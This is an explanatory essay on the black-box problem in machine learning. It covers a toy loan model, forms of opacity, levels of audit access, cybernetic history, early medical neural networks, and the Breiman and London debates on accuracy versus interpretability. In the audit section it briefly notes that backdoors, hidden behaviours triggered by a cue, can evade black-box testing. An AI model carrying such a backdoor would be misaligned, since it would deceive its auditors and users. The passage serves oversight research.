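# The black box problem in machine learning and the arguments about transparency built on it

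## What it means to call a model a black box

In machine learning, a black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow. In machine learning, a program takes its rules from examples instead of from a programmer. The resulting model is a formula, sometimes an enormous one, that turns facts about a case into a prediction. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, some American courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and systems such as ChatGPT use them to write text.

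Researchers have called neural networks black boxes since about 1990, and they have drawn conflicting conclusions from the term, partly because it covers several different conditions. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, point out that writers use it both as a diagnosis (nobody knows how the model works) and as a political complaint (the public cannot scrutinise it). Either can be true without the other, since a bank may keep a simple formula secret and a company may publish a model that no expert understands.

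### A loan model with seven weights

Suppose a bank wants to estimate the risk that an applicant will fail to repay. It looks at two facts, which are the model's inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if the applicant has high debt and 0 if not. The second, x₂, is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment before and 0 if not. The output is a risk score f:

f = 0.1 + 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.4 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The expression "max(0, …)" means: take the number after the comma, or zero if that number is negative. This last part of the formula contains a neuron, the basic unit of a neural network. It combines its inputs into a single number, its activation, which here is 1 when the applicant has both problems and 0 otherwise. With only two yes-or-no inputs there are four possible applicants:

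| High debt (x₁) | Missed payment (x₂) | Neuron's activation | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0 |

The model's weights are the seven numbers that determine these scores: the four visible multipliers and constants, plus the 1, 1 and −1 inside the neuron. Engineers call the neuron "hidden" because it sits between the inputs and the output, not because it is secret. Larger networks arrange their neurons in hidden layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

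Real credit scoring is fairly close to this toy example. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO builds its models by logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum like the first three terms above. FICO's inputs include an applicant's debt ratio and number of late payments.

A training program sets the weights, so the bank doesn't have to. Say the bank has records of 10,000 past loans and sets aside 2,000 as test data, leaving 8,000 as training data. The program starts from more or less arbitrary weights and adjusts them a little at a time to shrink the gap between the model's scores and the borrowers' actual outcomes. Suppose the weight of 0.4 starts at zero instead, and the others stay at the values above. A borrower with both problems then scores 0.6. If every such borrower in the training data defaulted, the correct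 score is 1, so the program raises the weight slightly, checks again, and repeats this until the weight reaches 0.4 and the gap closes. The other three kinds of borrower keep their scores throughout, because the neuron's activation is 0 for them.

The bank then scores the 2,000 test loans, which played no part in setting the weights. A model that had merely memorised its training cases would do badly on these loans. The check needs only predictions and true outcomes, so the bank can measure the model's accuracy carefully without examining the weights or knowing how the model works. But Lipton stresses that engineers usually draw training and test data from the same pool, so a good result does not show how the model will perform once borrowers or conditions change.

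### Following a model, and what size does to it

The loan model easily passes Lipton's strictest test of transparency, which requires that a person be able to take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.

Even here, a single weight can mislead a person who reads it alone. The weight on high debt is 0.2, but for an applicant who has already missed a payment, high debt raises the score by 0.6, from 0.4 to 1.0, because it also switches on the neuron. There is more than one defensible way to decide how much of that 1.0 is due to the debt. Shapley values, which share out a score among inputs, are one. The weights are also not unique, since doubling the three numbers inside the neuron and halving the 0.4 outside it would give every applicant the same score. Following the model therefore means following the whole calculation, which a person can do here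 because it is short.

Large language models, which produce text, use the same kind of arithmetic, but much more of it. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), the model uses only 16 of its 896 specialised blocks at a time, so 104 billion weights are active at once. Such a model writes its answer one fragment of a word at a time. To work out a single fragment, a person doing one multiplication for each active weight, at one per second, would need about 3,300 years.

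Someone who finished the 3,300 years of multiplication would have the right fragment but might have no idea why the model produced it. The loan model is easier to understand because its inputs are facts that any loan officer would recognise, and its one neuron has an obvious reading ("both problems at once"). The inputs of a large network are pixels or pieces of words, and training determines what its neurons respond to, without a designer planning each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an image model whose first layers may detect edges while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Researchers can sometimes recognise such patterns after training, but the report still describes the inner workings of general-purpose models as "poorly understood". *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) similarly concludes that even a person who holds all of a model's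 weights may be unable to trace what caused a particular output.

A readable model does not become a black box at any particular number of weights. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) reserves the term for systems whose learned logic is hard even for experts to inspect, and places the threshold on a spectrum of complexity. The type of model does not determine whether it is a black box. Lipton argues that a weighted sum with many inputs, or a very deep decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions), can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The loan model is a neural network, and it is far easier to read than a plain scorecard with 5,000 entries would be.

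### Secrecy, training and complexity

Complexity is only one reason a person may be unable to follow a model. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three forms of opacity, and the loan model can illustrate the first two.

The first form of opacity is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. If the bank keeps its formula secret, an applicant who scores 1.0 learns only that the answer is no. The second is what Burrell calls technical illiteracy. If the bank prints the formula on its rejection letter, an applicant who has never seen the notation is hardly better off, though a friend who remembers some algebra could quickly explain it. The third form arises from the way machine-learning algorithms work and the scale at which people use them. Kimi K3 is opaque in this way, and neither a published file nor a course in mathematics removes that opacity.

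The distinction matters because each form calls for a different remedy. The legal scholar Chesterman makes a similar threefold division in *AI's "Black Box" Problem* and asks what the law can do about each part. A court can order an owner to disclose a secret system. Judges can call experts to explain a system that takes specialist skill to understand, as they do in other technical disputes. Chesterman sees no such familiar tool for systems that are opaque by nature. His example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies its own programmers could not account for. For such systems, the choices are to find new kinds of explanation, accept that some decisions will have none, or bar machines from making those decisions.

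Whether secrecy or lack of training makes a model opaque also depends on who is looking. The bank's analysts can read the formula that the applicant cannot. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) make the general point that some opacity exists only for some users, whereas opacity from sheer complexity affects everyone equally. Calling a model a black box is therefore often incomplete without specifying for whom.

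A model can also be secret but simple. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for any model that is either too complicated for a human to comprehend or proprietary. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, has an unpublished formula, but Rudin cites evidence that the formula is probably simple. In one respect, outsiders are worse off with such a model than with a complicated public one, because they know the public model's inputs and form, while the owner of a secret model may refuse even to let researchers try it. Rudin adds that an owner who wants to keep a model secret has a reason to make it complicated, because outsiders can easily reconstruct a simple model from its outputs.

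### Black-box access

Software testers use the phrase in a fourth sense, to describe the tester's access to a model, whatever the model is like inside. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) borrows the term from security and software testing. A tester with black-box access can submit chosen inputs and study the outputs. White-box access lets the tester inspect everything inside the model, including the weights and activations, and train it further. Grey-box access lies somewhere between the two. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which means access to documents, training data and other information about how a developer built and deployed the system.

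Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that most people who use a chatbot or a search engine are in the black-box position. Users can learn a good deal from that position. Longo and Kudina, for example, mention gig workers who devise tactics for gaming Uber's surge pricing without ever seeing the algorithm.

A tester can learn everything about the loan model's behaviour with four queries, one for each possible applicant. The model returns scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0. The tester still does not know how the model computes them, because the formula 0.1 + 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.4x₁x₂, which contains no neurons, gives the same four scores, and so would a lookup table.

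With larger models, testers cannot observe even the behaviour in full. Thirty yes-or-no inputs can describe more than a billion different applicants, and a language model accepts far more possible texts than anyone could submit. Testers must therefore guess which inputs matter. Casper and colleagues warn that this makes testers prone to missing failures that ordinary tests do not trigger, such as backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain cue. They also cannot examine the model separately from any filters the company has placed around it.

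Cen and Alur view black-box testing more favorably. They argue that the evidence certainly comes from the system under test, that the same test works however the developer built the model, and that the owner does not have to hand over its code. But they treat black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, and concede that it shows nothing about a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. The two papers disagree less than the first one's title suggests, and mainly about how often an auditor needs more than black-box access.

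These senses combine in almost any way:

| Model | Does the owner keep it secret? | Could an expert with full access follow it? | What can an outside tester do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan formula, printed in the letter | No | Yes | Read it and query it |
| Loan formula, kept inside the bank | Yes | Yes | Query it, if the bank agrees |
| COMPAS | Yes | Probably | Perhaps not even query it |
| Kimi K3 | No | Not in full | Read every weight and query it |
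| The model behind ChatGPT | Yes | Not in full | Query it |

Whether an auditor can inspect a model is separate from whether they can understand it. An auditor who downloads Kimi K3 has white-box access because they can examine its weights, but the model is still a black box in the sense that they can't follow how those weights produce its outputs. If a bank only lets an auditor submit test applicants, the auditor has black-box access, even when the bank's model is simple enough to work through by hand.

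People have used the phrase to support at least five positions. Some hold that people should accept a model if it proves reliable, whether or not anyone understands it; Doboszewski and Elder take this view of astronomy, provided other methods offer independent checks. Others, including Rudin, hold that high-stakes decisions call for models simple enough for people to follow from the start. A third view is that large models are inherently opaque, so nobody can fairly demand an explanation of what they produce. Critics of institutions reply that the people who decided to buy the model, keep it secret and rely on it owe an account of those decisions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the weights and activations of trained networks, maintain that people can discover how a network works.

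## How neural networks came to be called black boxes

Engineers used the phrase "black box" decades before anyone applied it to a neural network, and they did not mean it as a criticism. *Building the Black Box* (Petrick, 2020) describes how cyberneticians, who studied control and communication in machines, animals and societies, adopted the idea from electronic engineers in the 1950s and 1960s. They hoped it would help them analyse complex systems of people and machines. Some of this interest grew out of wartime work. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named the field, spent part of the Second World War working on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would fly next. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) finds that this predictor and the engineering ideas around it, including black boxes, became Wiener's model for understanding the universe.

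### The engineer's sealed box

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby devoted a full chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to the method. The chapter begins with an engineer who is given a sealed box with terminals for input and output and has to deduce what they can about its contents. The problem sometimes arose literally, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Ashby thought a psychologist watching a rat in a maze faced the same problem, as did a child learning to work a door handle without seeing the mechanism behind it.

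The observer's method is to keep a record of the box's input and output at each step and then look for regularities. One of Ashby's examples has two possible inputs, α and β, and four possible outputs, f, g, h and j. After 17 entries, the record boils down to a small table:

| Current output | Next output if the input is α | Next output if the input is β |
|---|---|---|
| f | f | h |
| g | j | Never observed |
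| h | j | h |
| j | f | f |

Every combination that recurred in the record was followed by the same output, so the observer can predict what this box will do without knowing what is inside it. If the results had been inconsistent, Ashby would have had the observer look for a missing variable, as a chemist might trace erratic results to small amounts of chloride, or else settle for predicting averages.

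Ashby was just as definite about the limits. Everything the observer can learn is already in the record, and no amount of rearranging will add to it. Some states also never come back. The output g appears once, at the start, and nothing the observer does to the input can make it reappear, so the gap in the table stays. (Ashby's more dramatic example is an enemy mine that explodes during the investigation.)

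The most important limit is that a system's behaviour does not reveal its mechanism. Ashby describes a heavy wheel that turns on a spring and drags through liquid, and an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. With suitably matched values, the two machines give identical readings for any sequence of inputs. An observer who can see only the inputs and readings cannot tell them apart, however many tests they run. The same was true of the loan model and its neuron-free equivalent.

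Even keeping the record becomes impractical with a very large system, so Ashby advised asking a smaller question. An astronomer who obtained the path of every star in a cluster of 20,000 would have volumes of numerical tables, but might only need to know whether the cluster would contract into a ball or spread into a disc. Ashby hoped psychologists would study the brain in this way.

This account does not treat black boxes as defective. Ashby even argued that all real objects are black boxes. Even a bicycle, whose workings seem visible, is held together by forces between atoms that nobody sees, and a child can learn to ride it without knowing about them. *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* (2024) argues that humanities scholars who study AI took their idea of the black box directly from cybernetics. The name may well have come from there, but modern critics' objection to working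 without seeing the mechanism did not, because Ashby's observer expects to work that way.

### Rules and weights

The term "black box" became a criticism once neural networks had to compete with expert systems, which looked more open. In the 1970s and early 1980s, applied artificial intelligence mostly meant expert systems. An engineer interviewed specialists and wrote their knowledge as if-then rules, and a general-purpose program chained the rules together to reach a conclusion. For example, one rule might be that crushing chest pain in a sweating patient suggests a heart attack. When a doctor asked for reasons, the program could list the rules it had applied.

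Collecting the rules was the hard part. Dybowski and Gant write in *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks* (2001) that this "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck" turned attention during the 1980s to methods that extract knowledge directly from data, including neural networks.

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simple mathematical neuron in 1943, but people had to set its weights by hand. Around 1960, Frank Rosenblatt found a rule for setting weights automatically, though it worked only for networks with one layer of weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out this limitation in 1969, and many researchers left the field. In the mid-1980s, several groups independently discovered backpropagation, which starts from the error in the network's output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to that error.

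Backpropagation made networks with hidden layers trainable, and training determined what the hidden neurons responded to. Unlike an expert system's rules, which began as statements that a specialist had agreed to, a hidden neuron's weights began as arbitrary numbers, and the network could work well without anyone knowing what the weights had come to represent. In *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, Baron (1994) writes that one of the main drawbacks of networks in practical use is that they appear as black boxes, because they do not show how a given input leads to a given output.

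### Two chest-pain networks

Much of the early argument took place in medicine, where doctors have to answer for their decisions. Hart and Wyatt, two researchers in medical computing, had described the problems of building a chest-pain adviser by conventional methods, and around 1989 they tried neural networks instead. They repeatedly trained three-layer and four-layer networks by backpropagation on the records of 174 patients, then tested the best ones on 73 new patients. The three-layer network did better, but it was right only 70% of the time and missed 27% of the patients it should have flagged. Hart and Wyatt judged this clinically unacceptable. They still thought networks might have much to offer, but worried about undisciplined use and about how to validate such a system.

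In 1990 they argued that decision aids whose reasoning doctors cannot examine need a different kind of evaluation from transparent ones. A doctor can read an expert system's rules before it is used on any patient, and may spot one that would send home a patient with an unusual kind of heart attack, even if the test records contain no such patient. Nobody could check the network in their own study this way, so the test results were the only evidence that it worked. Those results came from just 73 patients. If the network's true accuracy were 70%, chance alone could easily produce a result anywhere from about 60% to 80% in a sample of that size. A transparent aid needs testing too, since sensible-looking rules can combine badly, but its evaluators can also use the rules themselves as evidence.

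Another chest-pain network soon did much better. In *Use of an Artificial Neural Network for Data Analysis in Clinical Decision-Making*, Baxt (1990) studied the records of 356 emergency patients, 120 of whom had had a heart attack. Baxt trained a network on half of the patients with heart attacks and half of those without, then tested it on the rest. A year later, Baxt reported a stricter trial on 331 new patients, in which the network detected 97.2% of the heart attacks and the doctors detected 77.7%.

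*The AI doctor will see you now*, an analysis of news coverage of medical AI, describes how the press and the medical profession received this trial. The Wall Street Journal reported that a computer "brain" had outperformed doctors. In an editorial published with Baxt's results, Guerriere and Detsky acknowledged that many doctors might be reluctant to trust a black box, but compared it to the intuition that doctors themselves rely on.

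The comparison has some force, because experienced doctors can't always say why a patient looks ill. But a colleague can question a doctor, and the law holds the doctor responsible. In *Prognostic models*, Wyatt and Altman (1995) argued that doctors must be able to see a model's structure and make sense of its predictions, because only then would the law treat them as "learned intermediaries" in a negligence case, meaning professionals who use their own judgement when applying a product to a patient's care. They therefore considered black-box models such as neural networks less suitable for clinical use.

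### What the medical critics objected to

The complaint did little to slow research. Dybowski (2000), in *Neural Computation in Medicine*, counted the articles on neural networks in Medline, a database of medical literature, and found 2 for 1990 and 473 for 1998. (Counts of articles do not show how many hospitals used the networks.)

According to Dybowski, the critics held that a non-specialist cannot understand how a network gets from a patient's data to its output, and that this makes the output unacceptable. The difficulty in understanding comes partly from doctors' training and partly from the networks, and Dybowski remarks that the mathematically minded have less trouble. Some of the opacity was therefore what Burrell calls technical illiteracy.

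Dybowski argued that a network could still be used for prediction. People would generally approve of using a statistical model if it was a reasonable choice for the problem, extensive tests showed acceptable accuracy over a wide range of cases, and someone monitored its performance afterwards. Dybowski considered a neural network only a non-standard statistical model and saw no reason to apply a different rule to it. The statistician Leo Breiman made a broader version of this argument a year later.

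But Dybowski conceded that an interpretable model can teach doctors a relationship they did not know, and can expose an error when it implies something that contradicts known facts. The second advantage weakens the case for relying on testing, because test cases from the same hospital records will share whatever is misleading in those records. A model of pneumonia risk from the 1990s later became the standard example of this problem. In 2006, *Context-sensitive autoassociative memories as expert systems in medical diagnosis* still reported a "common fear" of black boxes that the accuracy of medical networks had not dispelled.

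Wyatt had meanwhile questioned whether networks were more accurate. Dybowski quotes Wyatt on StatLog, a European project that compared 5 neural methods with 19 statistical and decision-tree methods on 22 datasets. A neural method came first on only one dataset, of DNA sequences. Traditional statistical methods came first on 15, including all three medical datasets. But Dybowski also cites the project's editors, who found that networks, used with care, gave the best or nearly the best predictions in almost every case. These findings can both be true, because a method can often come a close second and rarely win. Three medical datasets are too few to settle much, but on those three, a hospital that chose a network would have gained no accuracy to make up for its opacity.

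### Why a network with 50 weights was hard to read

The networks in this debate were tiny by present standards. *Diagnosing Breast Cancer from FNAs* (Ohno-Machado and Bialek, 1998) presents one that classified samples of breast cells as malignant or benign. It had nine inputs, five hidden neurons and one output. Each input was a feature of the sample, such as the uniformity of cell size, scored from one to ten. The network had 45 weights between the inputs and the hidden neurons, 5 more leading to the output, and a constant for each neuron. At one multiplication per second, a person could work through it for one patient in under a minute, which makes it about as transparent as a model can be by Lipton's strictest test.

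Ohno-Machado and Bialek trained the network on 460 cases, and it reached an AUC of 0.98 on 227 others. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case (here a malignant sample) above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But the researchers could not say what the network relied on. Logistic regression predicted about as well, so they expected the two models to depend on roughly the same features. To check, they used an index of relevance, which divides the sum of the squared weights associated with one input by the sum of all the squared weights.

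The results from the two models conflicted. Uniformity of cell size had the highest relevance in the network, at 0.34, but the regression procedure, which discards features that add little to the others, discarded it. The feature for mitoses (dividing cells) had the lowest relevance, at 0.01, but the regression kept it, and an independent pathologist considered it particularly important. Ohno-Machado and Bialek concluded that the index gave researchers no insight into the model.

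This is weaker evidence of opacity than it appears. When the same researchers ran a regression on each feature alone, uniformity of cell size was the best of the nine predictors. It probably dropped out of the full regression because other features, such as uniformity of cell shape, carried much of the same information. So even in the readable model, which features mattered depended on whether the researchers examined them singly or together. The index was also crude, because squaring a weight discards its sign, so the result cannot show whether a feature pushes the score up or down.

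The arrangement of the network did make its output hard to explain, though. Dybowski and Gant explain that in the usual multilayer network every hidden neuron helps determine every output, which they call a distributed representation. In the breast-cancer network, cell size can affect the output by five routes at once, and how much it does so depends on the other eight features, which feed the same neurons. No single number can describe that effect, just as none could describe the effect of high debt in the loan model.

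Dybowski and Gant describe an alternative, the radial basis function network, in which each hidden neuron responds mainly to cases that resemble a particular prototype. Usually only some of the neurons matter for any one patient, and if none responds, the patient is unlike anything in the training data. Such a network could be easier to interpret than Ohno-Machado and Bialek's even if it had more weights.

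Dybowski and Gant also list three forms an interpretation can take: a summary of how each input affects the output, a finite set of if-then rules, or a chain of steps from one patient's data to the result. Each step in the chain must mean something to the user. Working through the breast-cancer network's arithmetic by hand produces a chain of steps, but a step such as "hidden neuron 3 equals 0.62" means nothing to a pathologist.

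Researchers could sometimes work out what hidden neurons represented, and Baron's survey gives several examples. David Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people and the same pattern of relationships. Given a person and a relation, the network had to produce the relative. The researchers examined the weights and found one hidden neuron that tracked nationality, since people in matching positions in the two trees had weights of opposite sign. Other neurons tracked generation and branch of the family.

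Gorman and Sejnowski did something similar with a network that used three hidden neurons to tell sonar echoes of rocks from those of metal cylinders. The hidden neurons responded to the narrow-band echoes typical of rocks, each at its own frequencies, and when none responded, the output defaulted to "cylinder". Bochereau and Bourgine examined a third network, which chose the opening call in bridge, and found that four hidden neurons each specialised in one suit and another followed the number of points in the hand.

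These readings suggest that network size had little to do with the complaint in the 1990s. Distributed representation made networks harder to interpret, but not impossible. Researchers mainly lacked a general way to find out what a hidden neuron stood for. As Baron notes, each of these analyses depended on knowledge of its own subject and provided no method for interpreting other networks. By then, several groups were trying to extract if-then rules from trained networks automatically.

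Stephen Gallant had avoided the difficulty by deciding in advance what most of the neurons stood for. In his medical network, which Baron also describes, they stood for symptoms, diseases and treatments, and each was true (+1), false (−1) or unknown (0). Suppose a disease neuron has four symptoms as inputs, with weights of 5, −4, 2 and 1. If the first symptom is present and the second absent, they contribute 5 and 4, for a total of 9. The two unknown symptoms could subtract at most 3, so the program can conclude that the patient has the disease and print a rule that the first symptom without the second implies the disease. Doctors judged such rules "reasonable", but Gallant warned that many were not pertinent and offered the system as an aid for engineers building expert systems.

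Gallant's network shows that a model made of weights can produce explanations in medical terms. But a designer who fixes the neurons' meanings beforehand gives up part of the appeal of backpropagation, which could find useful categories by itself, such as nationality and generation in the family trees.

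## The case that an accurate model need not be understood

Dybowski defended medical networks by arguing that a thoroughly tested model deserves the same trust as any other statistical model. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman went further, arguing that people can learn more about the world from a black box than from a readable model. He drew on thirteen years as a consultant to clients who paid for predictions that worked. For the US Environmental Protection Agency, he built a decision tree that detected chlorine in chemical compounds with 95% accuracy. When a prominent statistician heard about the method, his or her first question was "What's the model for the data?"

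### Nature as the black box

In this essay the black box is nature itself, which turns facts about a case into an outcome through a process nobody sees. Most statisticians (98%, by Breiman's estimate) assumed a form for that process, such as a weighted sum plus random noise. They used the data to set the weights, then interpreted the weights as facts about nature. Breiman called this the data modelling culture. The algorithmic modelling culture, which included few statisticians but many computer scientists, treated the process as unknown and looked for any formula that predicted new cases well.

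Breiman objects that the first culture's weights describe its model of nature, so they can be easy to read but wrong if nature does not work by weighted sums. For example, one university statistician tested for sex discrimination in faculty salaries by regressing salary on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The weight on gender was statistically significant by the usual test, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. The test relies on salaries following a weighted sum, an assumption analysts at the time rarely checked.

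Standard goodness-of-fit checks may not reveal that a model fits poorly. Breiman simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled amount of nonlinearity, and the checks did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. Several models can also pass the same checks while differing in which inputs are important. Breiman therefore preferred to judge a model by its accuracy on test data.

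Breiman argued that simple models usually do worse by that test. He gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability. After he showed some Colorado judges a tree that analysed delays in criminal trials, one judge remarked to another that the people in District N had been dragging their feet, as one branch indicated. But he gave the tree only a B for prediction. A random forest, a method that Breiman helped develop, combines perhaps 100 trees. The program grows each tree from a different random sample of the training cases, with a random choice of inputs at each branch, and the trees vote on the answer. The forest made fewer errors than a single tree on all ten datasets that Breiman tried. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on one set of printed letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes dataset.

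Breiman gave the forest an F for interpretability because nobody can follow how 100 trees vote. He advised pursuing accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works. The ten comparisons support this only in part, because they show that a forest is more accurate than a single tree, which is one of many kinds of readable model.

### Breiman's hepatitis patients

Breiman's more surprising claim is that the forest also gives better information about the disease. He tested this on the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 inputs per record. In each of 100 runs, he set aside a random tenth of the patients and trained on the rest, and he then averaged the errors across the runs.

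| Method | Inputs used | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | None | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression | All 19 | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | Numbers 7 and 11 | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression | Number 12 | 15.7% |
| Random forest | All 19 | 12.3% |
| Random forest | Number 12 or number 17 | 14.3% |

A regression on inputs 7 and 11 alone did worse than predicting that everyone survives, even though a doctor who read the weights of the full regression in the usual way would have concluded that those two inputs mattered most.

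To find out which inputs the forest relied on, Breiman took patients left out of the training and shuffled the values of one input at a time among them. If the forest's errors rose sharply, the input was important. This test picked out inputs 12 and 17, which turned out to be close substitutes. Either one alone gave the forest most of its accuracy, and using both did no better. Breiman concluded that a model has to predict well before anyone should trust what it seems to reveal about the disease.

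This is a good argument against trusting a model merely because it is readable, but a weaker one for using the forest on patients. The gap between 17.4% and 12.3% is about eight people out of 155, and averaging over 100 runs does not enlarge the sample. One result in the table also helps the other side. After the forest had identified input 12, a regression on that input alone beat the regression on all 19 and misclassified about five more patients than the forest. A hospital could have used the forest to find the right input and then used a one-input formula on its wards.

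### Cox, Efron and the limits of prediction

The journal printed several replies with Breiman's essay. David Cox, whose model of survival times was one of the essay's targets, accepted that a black box may be best when new cases closely resemble the old ones, as in flood forecasting. But he argued that people often want predictions about conditions the data do not cover, such as the future course of the human form of mad cow disease in Britain, or the effect on American cancer rates of cutting medical X-rays by 10%. Records held back from the existing data cannot test a prediction about a policy that no one has tried. Cox thought predictions about new conditions needed some understanding of the underlying process.

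Breiman agreed in his rejoinder that where data are too scarce to settle a question and a decision cannot wait, a model can be built from "scientific common sense and subject-matter knowledge". He and Cox still disagreed about how often this happens. Breiman thought Cox had reduced black boxes to short-term forecasting and ignored fields such as genetics and astronomy, where the data were too large and complicated for anyone to begin with a formal model. He also pointed out that a book Cox had co-written included an analysis of 68 diabetes patients in which nobody had calculated how well the model predicted.

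The statistician Bradley Efron objected that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. The post office can use any method that reads addresses correctly, but most statistical studies are meant to find causes. Efron also distrusted contests between methods, since new methods tend to look better than old ones, partly because researchers put more effort into tuning them, and complicated methods are harder to criticise.

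Breiman answered that science itself moves from simple models to complex ones. Physicists accept general relativity although it is much harder to understand than Newton's laws, and extract what information they can from it. The analogy doesn't quite work, because physicists know what the terms of general relativity stand for, while nobody knows what an individual tree in a random forest stands for. Physicists can also apply the theory to situations that nobody has observed, and there is no comparable reason to expect a forest to work outside the conditions of its data.

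Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist, later tried to specify when a black box is good enough. One case is when the harm from a wrong answer is small compared with the benefit of a right one. In Holm's field, people have to trace objects in microscope images by hand, and a model that gets a few pixels wrong can still save a graduate student weeks of work. Another case is when the black box gives the best results available, as it might in reading medical scans. This case is the controversial one, because it includes decisions in which errors can kill. Holm also valued black boxes as a source of questions. A network trained on photographs of the retina could distinguish men's eyes from women's, a difference that no one had noticed, and researchers then went looking for the cause. But Holm granted that a black box cannot explain why a bridge collapses.

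### The two surgeons

According to *All Boxes Are Black*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people to imagine having cancer and choosing between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90% but cannot explain how it works. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

If the cure rates in Hinton's example are right, a ban on the AI surgeon is hard to defend, because ten more of every hundred patients would die. But the example assumes what is hardest to establish, that the AI is the better surgeon. Suppose the two surgeons are equally good, and each cures 95% of early cancers and 55% of late ones. The AI surgeon has treated 700 early cases and 100 late ones, so it has cured 720 of its 800 patients, or 90%. The human surgeon has treated 500 early cases and 300 late ones, and has cured 640 of 800, or 80%. These are the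 cure rates in Hinton's example, but a patient would gain nothing by choosing the AI.

A randomised trial would expose this, because it assigns patients to surgeons by lot and so gives both roughly the same mix of cases. Hinton's choice is therefore persuasive only if the AI surgeon has been through something like a trial. The data scientist Vicki Boykis mocked the example by offering a choice between an AI surgeon on outdated software and one that runs on a spreadsheet. Hinton's surgeon is an idealised machine, whereas hospitals would be buying a real software product.

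### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Peter Wang, the head of a software company, replied to Hinton that medicine is already full of black boxes, since anyone who takes a pill is weighing the odds of a cure against the odds of complications. The philosopher Alex John London has developed this argument most fully. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he complained that professionals overrate their own judgement and undervalue statistical methods that often outperform it. In 2019 he addressed the demand for explanations.

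London argued that the demand for explanation suits a field like structural engineering, where engineers know the relevant causes well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand and can explain their decisions by those causes. It suits medicine less well. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

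Medical treatments based on plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes as much breast tissue as possible, on the plausible theory that it would stop cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because the recipients were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than the comparison group. London concluded that where people know little about causes, careful testing matters more than explanation, and that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models is a "lethal prejudice".

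The history shows that doctors can be right to use a treatment they do not understand. But evidence about patients' health justified those treatments. A drug trial compares the health of people who took the drug with that of similar people who did not. A test set for a diagnostic model measures how often the model's answers match the ones already in the records. It cannot show whether anyone lives longer because a doctor saw the model's answers. The doctor may ignore them or already know the diagnosis, or the disease may have no effective treatment.

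Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, base their reply to London on this gap. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency of people to reject a program's advice even when following it would give better results. Experts are especially prone to it, and so are people who find the program opaque. Suppose a black box finds 90 of 100 cancers and doctors act on 80% of its findings, so that 72 patients get treatment. If an interpretable model finds only 85 but doctors act on 95% of its findings, about 81 patients get treatment.

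Those figures are invented, and Hatherley and colleagues do not cite a trial in which the less accurate model left patients healthier. They do establish that the outcome is uncertain until someone measures it. London, who would largely agree, called in 2019 for trials that compare a model with standard care and measure results that matter to patients, and for restricting each model to the tasks on which it has passed. If models are to be judged as drugs are, then a test-set score is an early step towards approval.

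Several researchers in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* make similar arguments. The cardiologist Eric Topol would use a model that had succeeded in prospective trials even if doctors had no idea why it worked. Isaac Kohane, a physician at Harvard, worries less about opacity than about how little anyone knows about the models' error rates over time. Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist, adds that doctors do not understand MRI scanners either. Her comparison is weaker, because the engineers who design a scanner know how it works and can say what would make it fail.

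### When the patients change

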